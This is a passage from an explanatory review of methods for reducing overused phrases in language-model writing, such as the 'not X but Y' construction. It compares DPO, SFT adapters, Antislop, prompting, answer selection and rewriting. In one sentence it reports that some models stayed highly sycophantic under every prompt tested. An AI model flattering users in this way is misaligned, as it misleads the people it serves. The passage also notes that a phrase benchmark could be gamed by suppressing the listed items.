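With DPO, the model learned to rank the plain answer above the emphatic one in the training pairs, but it kept using the construction when it wrote. DPO did reduce the banned phrases in Antislop. One likely reason for the difference is that each Antislop pair isolates the token where the phrase begins. Two whole answers differ in many places, so training can separate them without making the unwanted phrase less likely. The whole-answer training also used only 570 pairs.

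SFT nearly eliminated the construction, pushing its rate below the human one, which was about 14 for Italian speeches and 12 for essays. SFT produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users can attach to the model, Qwen2.5-7B, at any strength. At three quarters of full strength, the rate in essays was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate. In promotional texts, however, a quarter of full strength raised the rate from 68.5 to 96.0. Each of these figures comes from only 12 texts, so users would need a larger sample to find the right setting for each genre.

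The paper checked the adapter's texts for changes in meaning only informally. The adapter's success also doesn't show where the overuse came from, because SFT on plain answers could remove it whatever its origin. None of the remedies tests the paper's inference that preference training causes the overuse.

### Instructions, selection and rewriting

Users who can't retrain a model can tell it which phrases to avoid. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* links to prompting advice for GPT-6 Astra. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, this advice lists phrases to ban, including "delve into", "leverage" and "it's worth noting", because Astra tends to repeat phrases across sessions. But banning these phrases would miss others that Graphite found Astra overuses, such as "rather than".

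Instructions can also fail. Paech and colleagues warn that naming forbidden words may make a model use them more, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that prompts did not reliably control the tone of two models, which remained highly sycophantic under every prompt tested.

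The one-line instruction in *Artificial Epanorthosis* worked much better than these warnings suggest. It reduced the construction by about 70% in speeches and essays and by 48% in promotional texts, though the reduction in promotional texts was not statistically significant. It may have helped that the instruction included what to do (write affirmatively) as well as what to avoid.

The resulting averages are close to the human rates, but individual models differed widely. Given the same instruction, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus overcorrected and stopped using the construction altogether, while the smaller Claude Haiku only halved its use and must have remained well above the human rate.

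Choosing the best of several answers avoids forcing the model into unnatural phrasing, because the model writes each answer freely. *Artificial Epanorthosis* had the counting program pick whichever of six answers used the construction least, which reduced the rate by about two thirds. Since the same program picked the answers and measured the result, the reduction would probably look smaller to a human reader. This method also requires generating six times as much text. Having a model rewrite each answer affirmatively takes only one extra pass, and it reduced the count to zero. But rewriting can change what a text means. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which this happened even when the prompts asked only for grammar corrections.

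### Developers' claims of more natural prose

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both presented new models as clearer writers. Wu and colleagues describe an OpenAI note that uses side-by-side examples to show that GPT-6 Sol and Luna write with fewer stock terms, less awkward phrasing and less unimportant detail. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5.5 puts its main point earlier, after users had complained about opaque phrasing and jargon. Wu and colleagues treat such statements as design goals with selected demonstrations, because a few examples can't show how often a habit occurs across ordinary tasks.

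Graphite's counts give Anthropic's claim some support, because Opus 5.5 came closer to human vocabulary than Opus 5 did. Astra moved slightly further from human vocabulary, but this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, which concerns GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

Word counts don't measure whether a text makes its main point early or is easy to follow. User reports are more relevant, but they are anecdotal and mixed. In those collected by Wu and colleagues, a Hacker News user found Astra's writing denser and harder to read than earlier GPT models' writing, while a Tom's Guide reviewer thought Opus 5.5 edited less formulaically. If the Hacker News user is right, a model can lose its stock phrases and still become harder to read.

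### Does another word take its place?

When a model can't use a banned word, it has to write something else. Suppose it names its heroine "Elara" 80% of the time, "Lyra" 10% and various other names 10%. If banning "Elara" doesn't change the proportions among the other names, the model will use "Lyra" half the time.

FTPO is meant to prevent this by raising the probability of several replacements together. The diversity scores suggest that it didn't shrink the model's vocabulary much, whereas DPO reduced diversity by about a quarter with the longest list. But a model with a varied vocabulary could still overuse a phrase that nobody had banned.

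The Antislop software can have the model write again with the first list of phrases banned. According to a comment in its settings, these extra rounds catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ban. But the published settings for the list of 2,000 phrases add no phrases in later rounds, so the 92% removal rate covers only those found in the first search.

Paech and colleagues compiled a new list of the most overused words and phrases for a version of Gemma trained with FTPO. The list resembled those for human authors more than any other tested model's list did. The comparison used only the order of the items, so it doesn't show how much the model still overused them.

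Changes between commercial models look like one habit replacing another, but their cause is unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 uses "not X but Y" less often than its predecessors and "more than X" more often. Anthropic may have discouraged the first construction and accidentally encouraged the second, or the two changes may be unrelated. Replacement is most likely when the source of a habit remains. If a reward model gives high scores to emphatic contrasts, penalizing one form still leaves the others with high scores. That is a reason to correct the reward itself, as OpenAI did after the goblin case.

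A fixed list can contain only habits that someone has already found. The search patterns that Paech and colleagues used to block "not X, but Y" all require a negation, such as "isn't" or "no longer". The patterns reduced the construction to zero in one small model, but they would miss "more than X" and the "less X, more Y" that Claude Opus 5 overused. Public scores can have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues describe the Slop Score, a benchmark that gives set weights to overused words, contrasts and three-word phrases. A developer could improve a model's score by suppressing the listed items while new habits spread.

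Wu and colleagues recommend finding suspicious phrases in one sample of a model's writing and measuring them in another. To detect whether other overused words have replaced the corrected ones, researchers would also have to search the model's output again after each correction and compare its whole vocabulary with human writing of the same genre. This comparison would also show which words a correction has made too rare.
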